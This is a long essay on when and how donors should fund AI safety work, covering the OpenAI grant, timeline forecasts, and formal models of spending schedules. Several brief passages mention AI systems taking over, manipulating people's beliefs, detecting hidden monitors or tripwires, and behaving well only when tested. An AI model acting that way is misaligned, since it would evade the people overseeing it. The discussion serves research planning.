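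If he is right, the grant did little to speed up AI, and its value depends almost entirely on the board seat. *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* disputes some people's view that the seat was cheap because $30 million was only 3% of what OpenAI's funders had pledged. An organisation with so much money pledged might sell a seat cheaply because it gets something else in return, such as the approval of a funder known for worrying about AI risk. That approval could lead cautious researchers who would otherwise have stayed away to join OpenAI.

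It is hard to tell what Karnofsky achieved on the board. His defender in the discussion credited him with getting OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance, but gave no example of a decision Karnofsky changed. Open Philanthropy had said it would ask whether the partnership made a concrete difference to what OpenAI did. Without an answer, outsiders can't tell whether the money was well spent.

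### From several million dollars to $15 billion

The institute's 2011 estimate of the cost of building a friendly AI was far below what leading developers now spend. Citing a SpaceX filing, Next Wave Wire's *OpenAI’s $250 Million Jobs Push Arrives* (2026) reports that Anthropic is due to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power until May 2029, though either side can end the contract. The figures for OpenAI's expenses come from tax filings described in WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026).

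| Year | What the money was for | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | All the Singularity Institute's work | $0.5 million |
| 2011 | Its estimate for building a friendly AI | "several million" |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy's grant to MIRI | $1.25 million |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI | $10 million |
| 2018 | All the OpenAI nonprofit's expenses | $51 million |
| 2026 | Anthropic's computing contract with SpaceX | $15 billion |

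If "several million" meant $5 million, this one contract costs 3,000 times as much. At the contract's rate of spending, the institute's 2011 budget would last about 18 minutes and Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI about 18 hours. The comparison is slightly unfair, because Anthropic also uses computing power to serve paying customers, which the institute never planned to do. Still, the institute had imagined a small team with the right theory, whose main cost would be salaries, and the approach that worked needed enormous amounts of computation. Next Wave Wire also reports that OpenAI announced in February 2026 that it had raised $110 billion.

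In 2017, a donor could fund a noticeable part of a leading laboratory's budget. Open Philanthropy's $10 million a year equaled about a fifth of OpenAI's expenses in 2018. A donor who waited for clearer evidence that AGI was near would have found investors supplying so much money that a gift of the same size no longer mattered.

### Should donors pay builders?

People who support funding AI builders argue that some safety questions can't be studied without advanced systems. For example, a researcher may want to know whether a model behaves well only when it can tell that it is being tested. A small model that can't recognise a test won't help. Open Philanthropy made a broader version of this argument in 2017, when it predicted that leading laboratories would be essential for creating an environment where people could do safety research effectively.

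Researchers need access to such a system, but they don't have to build it. METR has measured the abilities of models from OpenAI and Anthropic without training any of them, and many developers publish models that anyone can download and alter. However, researchers who rely on access see only what the developer chooses to show them. Anthropic, for example, withheld the most important data behind METR's report on the company's pace of development. A donor could pay for independent testers, or for campaigns to give them a right of access, for far less than a competing laboratory would cost.

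The other argument for building is influence. A developer with a leading model can set an example on safety, and governments will listen to it. Its early funders may also get a say in how it is run. OpenAI's history shows that this influence is hard to keep as more money comes in. In 2019 OpenAI told investors that its mission came before their returns, and it gave the nonprofit's board control. The board removed Altman in 2023, but he returned within days. In 2025 OpenAI replaced the 2019 arrangement with a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh its stated mission against profit. The nonprofit kept formal control and received a 26% stake, as Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) reports.

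That stake is the best evidence for the other side, because early donations to a builder helped create a huge charitable endowment. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held shares and rights worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) relays a New York Times report that it is the largest charity in the US. If the foundation spent 1% of this on alignment research, that would be over $1.6 billion.

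So far it has spent very little on that. In 2024 it gave away $7.6 million, including $950,000 for alignment research at the University of California, Berkeley, and $1 million to an AI safety fund that has since closed. Its grants in 2025 came to about $41 million, or 0.02% of its holdings at the end of the year. It plans to give at least $1 billion in 2026, divided among medical research, jobs and communities, and what it calls AI resilience. That last category covers biological threats and the protection of young users as well as the safety of models. The early donors have no control over how it divides the money.

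The main argument against building is that each new laboratory speeds up the race to AGI. If a donation brings AGI forward, all safety researchers have less time to work. Suppose there are 1,000 of them and each costs $300,000 a year. Losing one week would mean losing about $5.8 million worth of their work. That week would also be one of the last before AGI, when they would have the most advanced systems to study.

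Builders reply that others would develop AI anyway, so one more careful laboratory has very little effect on when AGI arrives. A small donation today probably does change the date very little, because investors provide nearly all the money. But that also gives a company little reason to take the donor's advice, since it would hardly miss the donation. A donor could gain influence without speeding up AI only by contributing something scarcer than money, such as expertise or a reputation for caring about safety.

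### LawZero, Safe Superintelligence and computing time

Some projects combine research with building. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio launched the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 with about $30 million from donors, the same amount Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI. LawZero is developing what Bengio calls a "Scientist AI", a system that would estimate how likely statements are to be true and explain its reasons, but would have no goals of its own. The system could estimate the chance that an action planned by another company's AI agent would cause serious harm, and a simple rule would block the action if that chance was too high.

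The Scientist AI resembles the tool that Karnofsky described in 2012, and the institute's reply to him applies here too, because other developers will go on building agents. LawZero proposes using its system as a check on those agents. But to predict the effects of a very capable agent's actions, the Scientist AI might have to be about as capable as the agent, and training it could then cost as much as training a leading model. Donors can pay for research that tests the idea on a small scale, but a government or a large company would have to pay for a full-sized version.

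Safe Superintelligence is much closer to purely building AI systems. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, started the company in 2024 and said it would sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. Investors put in $1 billion that September and about $2 billion more in 2025. The company has published almost nothing about its methods, so outsiders can't judge how much of its work concerns safety. The Singularity Institute asked donors for similar trust in 2011, but Safe Superintelligence doesn't need donations.

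Donors can pay for experiments on large models without founding a laboratory by granting researchers computing time. For example, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, has let outside researchers use its computing cluster for free. Such grants do little to speed up AI development if the researchers study existing models, though a method that makes a model more reliable can also make it more commercially valuable.

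A fixed amount of computing power quickly becomes small compared with what leading developers use. In 2023 OpenAI promised to devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to alignment research over four years. If the computation used to train leading models grows 4.2-fold a year, a fifth of the 2023 amount is less than 0.1% of the 2027 amount. A donor who wants to support experiments on the newest models would therefore do better to promise a researcher money for each year's experiments than to buy a fixed stock of chips today.

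### How a timeline affects each choice

In 2011 Tallinn suggested research on "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut down an AGI if it began to behave unexpectedly. Testing them was premature then, whatever the date of AGI, because nobody had a system to test them on. A researcher could have listed ways a machine might detect a tripwire, but couldn't have found out which of them a real system would use. Researchers can now give a language model a task, hide a monitor in its environment and count how often the model detects it.

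Other research did not need such a system. A student in 2011 could already work on inferring drivers' values from their behaviour, and an economist could study why competing companies might neglect safety. A donor who thought AGI was forty years away could reasonably have paid for both but refused to fund an attempt to build AGI with methods that would soon be obsolete.

Shorter timelines strengthen the case for research that can produce results quickly with current systems. They also make it more tempting to fund an organization that builds AI systems, since there is less time to influence AI in any other way. But if the automated coder is two to four years away, a new laboratory would have only that long to raise billions of dollars, hire a staff and catch up with its rivals. If AGI is thirty years away, a new laboratory has time to catch up, but its early systems will be long out of date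 by then, and its founders may have sold control to pay for later ones.

For a donor who wants influence over an organization that builds AI systems, the relevant deadline is when investors become willing to fund it, because the donor's opportunity shrinks after that. This can happen many years before AGI. Investors became willing to fund OpenAI in 2019, when most AI researchers still thought that human-level machines were decades away.

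## Arguments about when alignment work is worth most

Tallinn's tripwires could not be tested until language models existed, but a student could start inferring drivers' values in 2011. In a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, Toby Ord asked which kinds of work on existential risks are better done early. Existential risks are dangers that could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects, and Ord used AI as his main example. He found one reason to delay work and four reasons to do some of it sooner.

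### Ord's five factors

Ord's reason for delay was what he called nearsightedness, meaning that the further off a danger is, the less people know about what form it will take and how to reduce it. He imagined someone who spends ten years making self-improving AI safer. She may then learn that AI wasn't the greatest danger, that another part of the AI problem mattered more, that ordinary AI researchers would have done her work anyway, or that regulating research would have helped more. She couldn't have known this at the start, but she would have achieved more by working later.

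The first reason to act sooner is course setting, which means finding out whether people are working on the right things and redirecting them if they aren't. For example, a movement might be training specialists in one risk when it needs people who can work on several, and the longer it waits to change, the more people it trains in the wrong skills.

Self-improvement is also more valuable when it comes early. A student who takes a degree at the start of a career can use it for forty years. The sooner an organisation that raises $10,000 a year learns how to raise $1 million, the more it gains.

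Growth is the use of resources to produce more resources. Ord expected money in the stock market to buy twice as much labour after two or three decades, and he thought an hour spent recruiting people could well produce a hundred hours of later work. A movement that grows by 20% a year becomes about 95 times larger in 25 years, so a hundredfold return on recruiting is possible over that period. At the same rate, it grows only about ninefold in 12 years and doubles in four. Ord also warned that growing too fast can change a movement's values or make it collapse.

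Serial depth is the number of steps that people must take one after another. Builders can't start the second storey of a skyscraper before the first is up, however many of them there are. If alignment needs a long chain of discoveries, a funder can't make up for a late start by hiring hundreds of researchers in the last year. Ord was less sure of this factor than of the others. The business examples he knew of involved a couple of years at most, which would justify starting a few years before a deadline but not decades.

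He guessed that specific research done in 2014 could easily be worth less than a tenth of the same work done later, and that work on growth or direction could be worth ten times as much. He therefore advised building up people, money and influence first and leaving most of the specific research for later decades. He made exceptions for early research that would show whether a risk was real, make the subject respectable to academics, or give a movement something concrete to recruit people with.

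That advice depended on there being 25 to 35 years left, an assumption Ord based on the median answers in Müller and Bostrom's poll, 2040 and 2050. By 2026 his own median for transformative AI was 2038. Someone who followed the 2014 plan should therefore be moving from recruitment to research, because a new recruit now has only about 12 years to recruit others and do useful work. AI governance has grown from almost nothing to hundreds of practitioners, which suggests that starting with recruitment was sound.

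### Why unlikely early dates can deserve more work

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, gave another reason for doing more research in the short term. If AGI arrives in ten years, only the people who work on safety in those ten years can help, but if it arrives in fifty, many others will also be able to help, and they will probably be richer and better informed.

Extra alignment work is worth less when many other people are doing it. Nobody knows how hard alignment is, and it might take 100 researcher-years or 100,000. Cotton-Barratt argued that when the uncertainty is that wide, each doubling of the total work should add roughly the same chance of success. Going from 100 to 200 researcher-years would then help as much as going from 10,000 to 20,000, so one extra researcher-year would be worth a hundred times more in the first case.

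He compared work that would help if AGI came "soon", within 20 years, with work that would help if it came "later", 20 to 70 years away. His first model multiplies three ratios:

V = P × N × R

The value of extra work on the case where AGI arrives soon, divided by the value of extra work on the case where it arrives later, is the product of three factors. The first is the probability of the soon case divided by that of the later case. The second allows for nearsightedness, and is above 1 if people can choose useful work better for the soon case. The third is the total work the later case will receive divided by the total for the soon case. The median guesses of a few researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. By these guesses, extra work on the soon case was worth about three times as much, although that case was less than a quarter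 as likely.

The second model assumes that work attracts more work. If a donor raises the total done so far by 1%, the total stays 1% higher until AGI arrives, however long that takes. The later case then loses its disadvantage, and the comparison depends on how much work each case has already received. The median guess was that the later case had received three times as much, which makes V 0.22 × 3, or 0.66. Work on the later case is then worth about one and a half times as much as work on the earlier one.

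Cotton-Barratt thought the truth lay somewhere between the two models, and concluded only weakly that the early case deserved more attention. The guesses varied too much for a firmer conclusion. In the first model, the value of work on the early case ranges from one-eighth that of work on the later case, using the lowest guess for every ratio, to about 150 times, using the highest.

P is the ratio that has changed most clearly since 2015. Researchers in AI Impacts' latest survey gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2042, so they now think it more likely to arrive in the next twenty years than in the fifty after that. If P is 1 and the other medians stay the same, V is 15 in the first model and 3 in the second, and both favour the soon case. More people now work on AI that might arrive soon, which lowers R. But the first model would favour the later case only if the soon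 case were to receive more than one and a half times as much work in total as the later case.

Cotton-Barratt's argument is mainly about which AGI date to prepare for, and only indirectly about when to give. A donor preparing for AGI in 2045 can give in 2026 or in 2036, but a donor preparing for AGI in 2030 has to give within the next few years.

He also thought that people would neglect early dates for AGI out of embarrassment. Someone who spends twenty years preparing for an event with a 1% chance will almost certainly look foolish afterwards, even if the decision was right. But he thought a large group that seemed sure AGI was near could also discredit the whole subject if AGI failed to appear.

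### Hanson's case for waiting

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, shares that last worry and thinks most of the work should wait. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in September 2019, he put AGI at least a century away and perhaps several. He argued that people who wait will know more about the problem and have more money to spend on it. He compared early work on AI safety to asking people in the year 1000 to found a field studying nuclear war. He said a dozen people could be enough to keep watch, or perhaps 100 if their work also advanced other subjects, such as decision theory.

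Hanson had also argued this point with Wei Dai in the comments on Dai's *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk*. Hanson had written that the main reason to hurry was still the "foom" scenario, in which a single AI improves so suddenly that it takes over the world before anyone can respond. Dai listed reasons to hurry that would apply even if change were gradual. For example, aligned systems might cost more to design and run, so if the first human-level systems weren't aligned, aligned ones might never catch up. Very capable systems might also learn to manipulate people's beliefs and values. Hanson answered that if a problem comes with enough warning, people can move money and researchers to it then. He thought that solving a problem depends much more on the total resources devoted to it than on how long people have.

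Hanson's claim about the date has held up poorly. In the discussion with Dai, he said he would happily bet against Paul Christiano's forecast of a 15% chance that human labour would be obsolete within ten years and a 35% chance within twenty. He called these predictions "crazy extreme". A 35% chance by the late 2030s is now close to the average AI researcher's forecast for high-level machine intelligence.

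Hanson asked experienced researchers how far their part of AI had come toward human-level ability in twenty years, and projected the same pace forward. If a field had covered a tenth of the distance, the rest would take 180 years. He conceded that this method would fail if conditions changed, and they did when developers' effective computing power began to grow about tenfold a year.

The evidence still doesn't rule out several more decades before AGI. Hanson wanted to judge progress by how many jobs computers take over, and by that measure AI has much further to go. In the 80,000 Hours episode *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Rob Wiblin lists the rapid growth of AI revenue among the year's main evidence, but also the trouble AI still has running a business. He counts the gap between AI's performance on clean and messy tasks among the four biggest unresolved questions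 in AGI forecasting.

Hanson's advice to keep only a few people on watch can be checked against his own rule. He told AI Impacts that the time needed to build a field should roughly match the time until people need it, and that being wrong by a factor of ten would be crazy. AI governance took about ten years to build. Starting a similar field in 2019 would have been ten times too early if AGI were coming in 2119, but if AGI comes between 2030 and 2045, that start left 11 to 26 years, which is about right or somewhat early and well within Hanson's factor of ten.

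The claim that there will be enough warning is harder to judge. In a later post, *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, Hanson wrote that people have usually learned to control systems by understanding in detail how they work, and that technologies usually improve in many small steps. There is evidence for both points. Language models now let researchers run experiments that nobody could have designed in 2011, and METR's time horizons have risen fairly steadily. But steady progress can still be fast. A donor who took the release of GPT-4 in March 2023 as the warning, and then paid for a student's five-year doctorate, would have a trained researcher in 2028. As of April 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder is mid-2028.

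### The replies to Hanson

Several people in the discussion disputed Hanson's view that total resources matter more than time. One compared alignment to inventing general relativity, and said that fifty Einsteins would not have done it fifty times as fast. Another guessed that a software project's output is proportional to the time spent multiplied by the logarithm of the number of programmers. On that formula, ten programmers working for ten years produce five times as much as a hundred working for one year, for the same wages. This guess quantifies Ord's idea of serial depth, but it wouldn't hold if alignment needed a single breakthrough, since separate teams could then look for it at the same time.

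Dai's strongest reply was that the safest approaches to alignment required answers to hard philosophical problems, which might take a century even if people started at once. He thought it would be "pretty hopeless" to start only when there was a clear ten-year warning. Hanson doubted that solving such problems would help much, and expected the useful work to come once people could see what real systems were like.

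Developers have since trained useful assistants without solving those problems, because models trained on human writing learn a lot about what people want. That supports Hanson's view for present systems. Nobody has tested whether the same methods will work on systems far more capable than people, for which Dai expected the philosophy to matter.

Shorter timelines create a different difficulty for Dai's argument. If the philosophy takes a century and AGI arrives within twenty years, even work that starts now won't finish in time. The argument then supports slowing AI down, or finding approaches that are nearly as safe without the philosophy. Dai thought other approaches deserved more attention for this reason.

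His other reply was that researchers can't be saved up like money. If one person stops working on alignment today, that doesn't produce two researchers in ten years. This seems right, and if anything it understates the loss, because a researcher who keeps working can train others. Hanson could answer that people can do other useful work now and switch later, but they would still have to learn the subject first.

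Dai extended the point to donors. He expected alignment to have plenty of money once the warning signs were clearer, so money saved until then would add little. He was partly right, since the OpenAI Foundation's endowment alone is enormous, but so little of it has gone to alignment research that a donor who saved money in 2019 would still find good uses for it. How much a donor should spend each year is a separate calculation that depends on investment returns as well as the date of AGI.

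### Leverage in 2027, 2035 and 2045

Dai and Hanson both wrote as if early work were meant only to reduce the risk from AI. Forethought's January 2026 research note, *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, takes into account how good the future would be if the work succeeded. Forethought uses "leverage" for the expected effect of a resource if a given timeline turns out to be true. To decide which date to prepare for, a donor has to multiply the leverage at each date by the probability of that date.

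Forethought compares three cases, in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. For work that aims to stop AI systems taking over from humanity, it calculates the impact like this:

impact = reduction in the risk of takeover × value of the future without a takeover

A grant that cuts the risk by one percentage point is therefore worth twice as much in a world whose future would be twice as good. To estimate the second term, Mia and Will at Forethought each guessed the probability of avoiding four ways the future could go badly even without a takeover. Each probability assumes that the world has avoided a takeover and the problems in the rows above. Each cell gives Mia's figure first, then Will's.

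| Probability of | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| avoiding control of nearly everything by fewer than 20 people | 76%, 80% | 80%, 87% | 75%, 80% |
| avoiding other catastrophes, such as wars and pandemics | 97%, 99% | 96%, 97% | 95%, 96% |
| giving power to people with good enough values | 57%, 16% | 65%, 20% | 55%, 14% |
| avoiding failures of moral reflection or of cooperation | 50%, 35% | 55%, 42% | 40%, 40% |

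Multiplying the numbers in each column gives the relative value of the future. It is 29% higher in the 2035 case than in the 2027 case by Mia's figures and 54% higher by Will's, which Forethought rounds to 30–50%. The reasoning is that if AI research is automated in 2027, progress will probably be very fast, institutions will have little time to respond, and a small group could more easily seize power. By 2035 the world would have had eight more years to learn and prepare.

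The 2045 case comes out worse than the 2035 case, mainly because China would be about as likely as the United States to lead in 2045, and both forecasters expected power to be more concentrated if China won. Forethought puts the 2035 case 93% above the 2045 case on Mia's figures. However, her probabilities multiply to 0.157, not the 0.14 in the note, which would make the difference about 75%.

All of these numbers are judgments. Mia calls several of hers "illegible guesses", and her estimate of the chance that people with good enough values will have power differs from Will's by about a factor of three or more. Most of the advantage of 2035 over 2027 comes from the last two rows, whose questions are the hardest to define, let alone measure. Forethought concedes that the same exercise on another day could have put the 2027 case first. It thinks the more important lesson is that the calculation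 should include the value of the future.

The first term, the reduction in risk, depends on who is doing the work. Forethought thinks that experienced researchers and policy specialists who can start immediately may well be able to reduce the risk more than 1.5 times as much in the 2027 case as in the 2035 case, which would outweigh the better future in the 2035 case. It doubts that money has the same advantage, since a field short of trained people can't usefully spend tens of billions of dollars in two years. It concludes that efforts to prevent a takeover have the most leverage if AI research is automated two to ten years from now, with direct work strongest at the short end of that range and funding at the long end.

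The claim about funding is also a judgment, and it is much stronger for large foundations than for small donors. Tens of billions of dollars may be too much to spend by 2027, but $100,000 could still cover a year's salary for a researcher with a half-finished project. Forethought also expects that if progress is slower, donors might be able to pay human-level AI systems to do safety research, which is William MacAskill's reason for saving money now.

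Which scenario a donor should prepare for depends on how likely each one is, as well as on how much leverage a grant has in it. Suppose a grant would reduce the risk twice as much if AGI arrives in 2027 as in 2035, and the future is worth 40% more in the 2035 case. The grant then has 43% more leverage in the 2027 case. But a donor who thinks the 2035 case is three times as likely should still prepare for 2035, because the expected impact is 2.1 times as large.

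### Spreading work across dates

In *Broad Timelines*, Ord recommends preparing for both early and late arrival of transformative AI. He wants governments and academics to do more to prepare for an early arrival, but he suspects that people who already work on AI risk may have moved from hedging against one to betting on it. His 80% range for when transformative AI will arrive runs from three years to a hundred, so he wants some of them to found organisations, train students and do foundational research, which will help only if there is enough time. If an option that takes five to ten years to produce results would be someone's best choice before considering the chance that AI arrives first, he guesses that it will remain the best about half the time after accounting for that chance.

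He also expects the world to be very different if AGI arrives late. By 2035 other companies may lead, the technology may have changed, and unemployment caused by AI may have altered what voters will accept. A donor preparing for that world should put less money into projects that depend on today's companies and politicians.

One reader replied that most people should still concentrate on short timelines. He estimated a 25% chance that AI research would be fully automated within two and a half years, and a 50% chance within five. He also argued that work aimed at an early date usually stays useful if AGI comes later, while work aimed at a late date is less useful if AGI comes early. For example, a method for detecting deception in today's models might still help in 2040, but a training programme for schoolchildren would do almost nothing by 2028.

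The reply is convincing for research that leaves behind trained people and tested methods, and Forethought agrees that such work builds a community that can later turn to other problems. It is less convincing for research tied to a particular kind of model, because a method for reading the internal workings of one design may fail on its successor. If everyone works on the early case, nobody will have founded the organisations that a later donor would want to fund.

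### If the date is not fixed

Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, a group that campaigns to halt the development of more powerful models, thinks people give all of these forecasts too much attention. Elmore (2025) argues in *Enough about AI timelines* that a plan which changes with every new forecast is too fragile to be worth pursuing. She has seen people drop projects that might do most good in 2029 and spend months looking for faster ones, which usually turned out worse. They treated their median date for AGI as a cut-off, even though a campaign that will peak in 2029 may already do some good in 2026.

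She is right about small revisions. A donor whose median forecast moves from 2033 to 2032 has no reason to cancel a grant. Several people who replied to her pointed out that large changes are different. One said that philanthropists' good reasons to spend later become much weaker if the key decisions will come within a few years. Benjamin Todd, who advises people on careers, agreed that nobody should adjust plans month by month, but thought many people should have reconsidered theirs after forecasts shortened so much between 2022 and 2024.

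A donor can also try to change when AGI arrives, as in Elmore's preferred plan. Michael Dickens replied to her that slowing AI down, ideally through an international treaty, would help in more possible futures than any other plan, because nobody will ever be confident about how AI will develop. Even a small chance of success could be worth a lot. If a campaign raised the chance of a ten-year delay by one percentage point, the expected delay would be about five weeks, or about $30 million worth of working time for the 1,000 safety researchers imagined earlier.

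Nobody knows what it would cost to raise the chance by that much, and a campaigner's estimate deserves the same caution as a laboratory's. People also disagree about when to campaign. A commenter cited the researcher Carl Shulman's concern that pushing for a pause too early could spoil the chance of getting one when AI is improving fastest. Elmore answered that campaigns gain influence by being active, and that a warning incident will help only if people have already heard of a pause.

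Forethought's figures don't settle whether a delay would be good either. They seem to imply that automating AI research in 2035 would be better than in either 2027 or 2045. But they describe worlds in which progress is slow because the technical problems are hard, so AI would probably also improve slowly once it could do the research. If governments stopped development for eight years and then allowed it again, developers might have far more chips and move much faster than Forethought assumes for 2035. On the other hand, if China had signed the treaty that stopped development, the race that lowers the value of the 2045 case might not happen.

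## Mathematical models of how fast to spend

Ord and Hanson disagreed about how early work on AI risk should begin, but neither calculated how much of a fund a donor should spend each year. Others have tried to calculate this with models in which the best spending schedule depends on when AGI arrives and how quickly returns diminish as spending increases. Nobody has measured that rate of diminishing returns well.

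### Two chances to give

The trade-off between giving now and investing is easiest to see in an invented example. A donor has 1 unit of money at the start of a decade and spends a share x of it on research at once. AGI arrives within the decade with probability p, and any money still invested is then useless. If AGI doesn't arrive, the invested money grows by a factor G and the donor spends all of it at the end of the decade. The benefit is the square root of total research spending, so four times the money does twice the good. The donor wants the x that maximises

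p√x + (1 − p)√(x + (1 − x)G)

Spending one more dollar now adds a dollar of research if AGI comes early. If AGI comes late, it costs the donor only the investment growth, because research done now still counts later. Let g stand for that growth, G − 1. The donor should move money to the present until the expected gain equals the expected loss, which happens at

x = p²G / ((1 − p)²g² + p²g)

or at 1 if the formula gives more than 1. At 5% a year after inflation, G is 1.63. The last column of the table shows the best share if the benefit is total spending to the power 0.3, so that extra money loses its effect faster.

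| Chance of AGI within the decade | Share to spend now (square root) | Share to spend now (power of 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 13% |
| 20% | 23% | 37% |
| 30% | 58% | 69% |
| 40% | 100% | 100% |

The middle column rises steeply because the formula squares the odds of early AGI. At the best x, the ratio of research spending if AGI comes early to research spending if it comes late equals the square of p/((1 − p)g). When p goes from 10% to 20%, the odds rise from 1:9 to 1:4, a factor of 2.25, so the spending ratio rises by a factor of about 5. With the 0.3 power, the exponent on the odds is about 1.4 instead of 2, so the shares change less. In both columns, the donor should spend everything once p reaches g/G, which is 39% here.

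The best share also depends on the investment return. If p is 20%, raising the return from 5% to 8% a year lowers the best share from 23% to 10%, and a donor who expected a tenfold return over the decade would spend less than 1%.

Choosing the wrong share reduces the benefit less than the table might suggest. With the square root and p at 20%, a donor who spends 50% now instead of the optimal 23% loses about 1% of the benefit, and one who spends 5% loses slightly more. Spending nothing loses nearly 5%, and spending everything nearly 7%. A donor who is unsure of p can therefore do fairly well with a moderate share.

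### Patience and leftover money

The economist Philip Trammell studied how a "patient philanthropist" should spend. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, list his assumptions as constant interest rates, diminishing returns to spending, and a low discount rate that allows for existential risk. Apart from that risk, a donor who cares as much about people in 2100 as about people today has little reason to hurry, and should therefore invest most of the money and spend it slowly to have more to give later.

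A textbook model shows how AGI changes this result. Suppose the good done each year equals the square root of that year's spending and doesn't last beyond the year. The best plan is then to spend a constant share of the capital each year, equal to twice the discount rate, minus the interest rate. With 5% interest and a 3% discount rate, the donor spends 1% of the capital a year. If there is also a 5% chance each year that AGI arrives and makes money useless, the discount rate rises to 8% and the best share rises to 11%. The median date of AGI in this example is about 14 years away.

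*How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety* (Dickens, 2021) presents a model in which the chance of AGI varies over time. All donors to AI safety act as one, and decide once per decade how much to spend on research. The amount of research needed to make AGI safe and the date AGI will arrive are both uncertain, and each follows a log-normal distribution, which rises to a peak and then trails off slowly. If the donors have paid for enough research when AGI arrives, humanity survives and the donors' utility is the logarithm of their remaining capital, but otherwise everyone dies and the donors' utility is zero.

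If the median forecast for AGI is 2050, spending under the best schedule peaks at about 3% of capital a year. If the median is ten years away, the best schedule is to spend 5% a year for the first decade and 1–2% a year afterwards if AGI still hasn't arrived. If the median is a hundred years away, the best schedule is to spend nothing for 50 years and about 1% a year after that.

These rates are low partly because the donors can enjoy their leftover money after AGI. In an earlier version of the model, leftover money had no value, and donors spent a much larger share each decade, sometimes everything they had left. Dickens thought this version made the question trivial. But it better fits a donor who has already set money aside for alignment, because any of that money left after AGI will have failed to serve its purpose. Cook later guessed that capital would most likely be useless after AGI,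 and that giving more aggressively therefore made sense.

Another problem is that the logarithm's value depends on whether the donors count in dollars or in millions of dollars. Halving a fortune of $1 billion reduces their gain by 10% if they count in millions, but only by about 3% if they count in dollars. Under the model's rules as Dickens describes them, donors who count in dollars should be more willing to spend. The finding that shorter timelines call for faster spending is much more reliable than the exact rates.

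In reply to a question, Dickens also applied the model to people's time. He assumed that the field had 1% of the labour it would probably need, that recruiting and training earned a 20% return, and that the median date for AGI was 2050. The best plan was to devote all labour to recruiting and training until 2050, then about 30% of each decade's labour to research. In this model, there is an even chance that AGI arrives before 2050, when nobody would have done any research. The plan can still come out best because such a small field is very unlikely to finish the work early. He got a similar result when he let researchers keep working from one decade to the next, but wasn't sure he had modelled this correctly.

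### Money, research and influence

Cook and Corlouer imagine a single funder who controls all the money for reducing AI risk and divides each year's spending between research and influence. Research includes knowledge, trained people and safe models. Influence means some control over how others develop AGI, for example through personal connections or laws. In the equations below, M is the funder's money in millions of dollars, R and I are the accumulated stocks of research and influence, and a and b are the yearly spending on each. A prime marks the yearly rate of change, and the numbers are the best guesses used for the main results.

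M′ = rM − a − b

The fund grows at a rate r and shrinks by what the funder spends. The rate starts at 20% a year, because the money committed to the effective altruism movement had grown about that fast since 2015. It then falls towards 8.5%, the historical return on American shares.

R′ = a^0.3 · R^0 − 0.03R

Because of the 0.3 power, doubling a year's research spending adds only 23% to that year's research. Ten years at $100 million a year therefore produce five times as much research as one year at $1 billion, the same ratio as the software formula in the last section gave. This strongly favours steady spending over saving for a final burst. R^0 equals 1, so existing research doesn't affect how much new research a given amount of money produces, though one of the tests changes that exponent. The final term represents research going out of date at 3% a year.

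I′ = c · b^0.2 · I^0.3 − 0.25I

Doubling a year's spending on influence adds only 15% to the influence gained, but existing influence makes it easier to gain more. The factor c represents competition from others who want to steer AI. It falls from 1 in 2015 to 0.6 in 2022 and eventually to 0.02, when influence costs fifty times as much as it did in 2015. Influence also halves every 2.8 years. At that rate, less than a tenth of whatever influence Open Philanthropy gained over OpenAI in March 2017 would remain in late 2026.

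Research and influence together determine "preparedness", S:

S = (0.6R^0.3 + 0.4I^0.3)^(1/0.3)

With these values, research can partly make up for a lack of influence, and the reverse. The probability Q that AGI goes well if it arrives at a given moment is an S-shaped function of preparedness:

Q = 1 / (1 + e^(−l(S − S₀)))

S₀ is the preparedness that gives a 50% chance of success, and l sets how steep the curve is. In the "easy" case, the chance of success would have been 25% if AGI had arrived in 2022, and l is 0.2. These values are 10% and 0.1 in the "medium" case, and 4% and 0.05 in the "hard" case. Raising the chance from its 2022 level to 50% would take 5.5 more units of preparedness in the easy case, 22 in the medium case and 64 in the hard case.

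The funder wants to maximise U, which combines success with the uncertain date of AGI:

U = ∫ Q(t) · p(t) · e^(−0.02t) dt

Here t is the number of years from the start, and p(t) is the probability density of AGI arriving at t. The funder multiplies the chance of success at each future date by the probability of arrival and adds up the results. The last factor is a discount of 2% a year for other disasters that could make the work useless, so success in 2100 counts about a fifth as much as success in 2022.

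The funder may also get a warning that AGI is a fixed time away and spend a fraction of the remaining money before it arrives. If so, Q depends on research and influence after this spending. Cook and Corlouer guessed that the warning might come half a year ahead and that the funder could then spend a tenth of the remaining money. They expected this to buy very little research, because only a few people inside the leading laboratory would have the necessary access. Their main results assume no warning.

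Optimal control theory, the mathematics of steering a system over time, gives conditions that the best schedule must meet. At every moment, the last dollar spent on research, the last dollar spent on influence and a dollar kept in the fund must add the same amount to U. A computer searches for a schedule that meets these conditions, but the one it finds may be better only than similar schedules, and a very different one could be better still.

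### From 5% to 35% a year

The table gives the average share of the fund to spend each year from 2022 to 2030, followed by the gain in U over spending a fixed 4% a year. Cook and Corlouer estimated that donors were spending at most 3%.

| Difficulty | AGI median 2030 | AGI median 2040 | AGI median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25%, gain 38% | 18%, gain 18% | 15%, gain 12% |
| Medium | 30%, gain 39% | 12%, gain 15% | 10%, gain 12% |
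| Hard | 35%, gain 12% | 6–8%, gain 6% | 5–9%, gain 2% |

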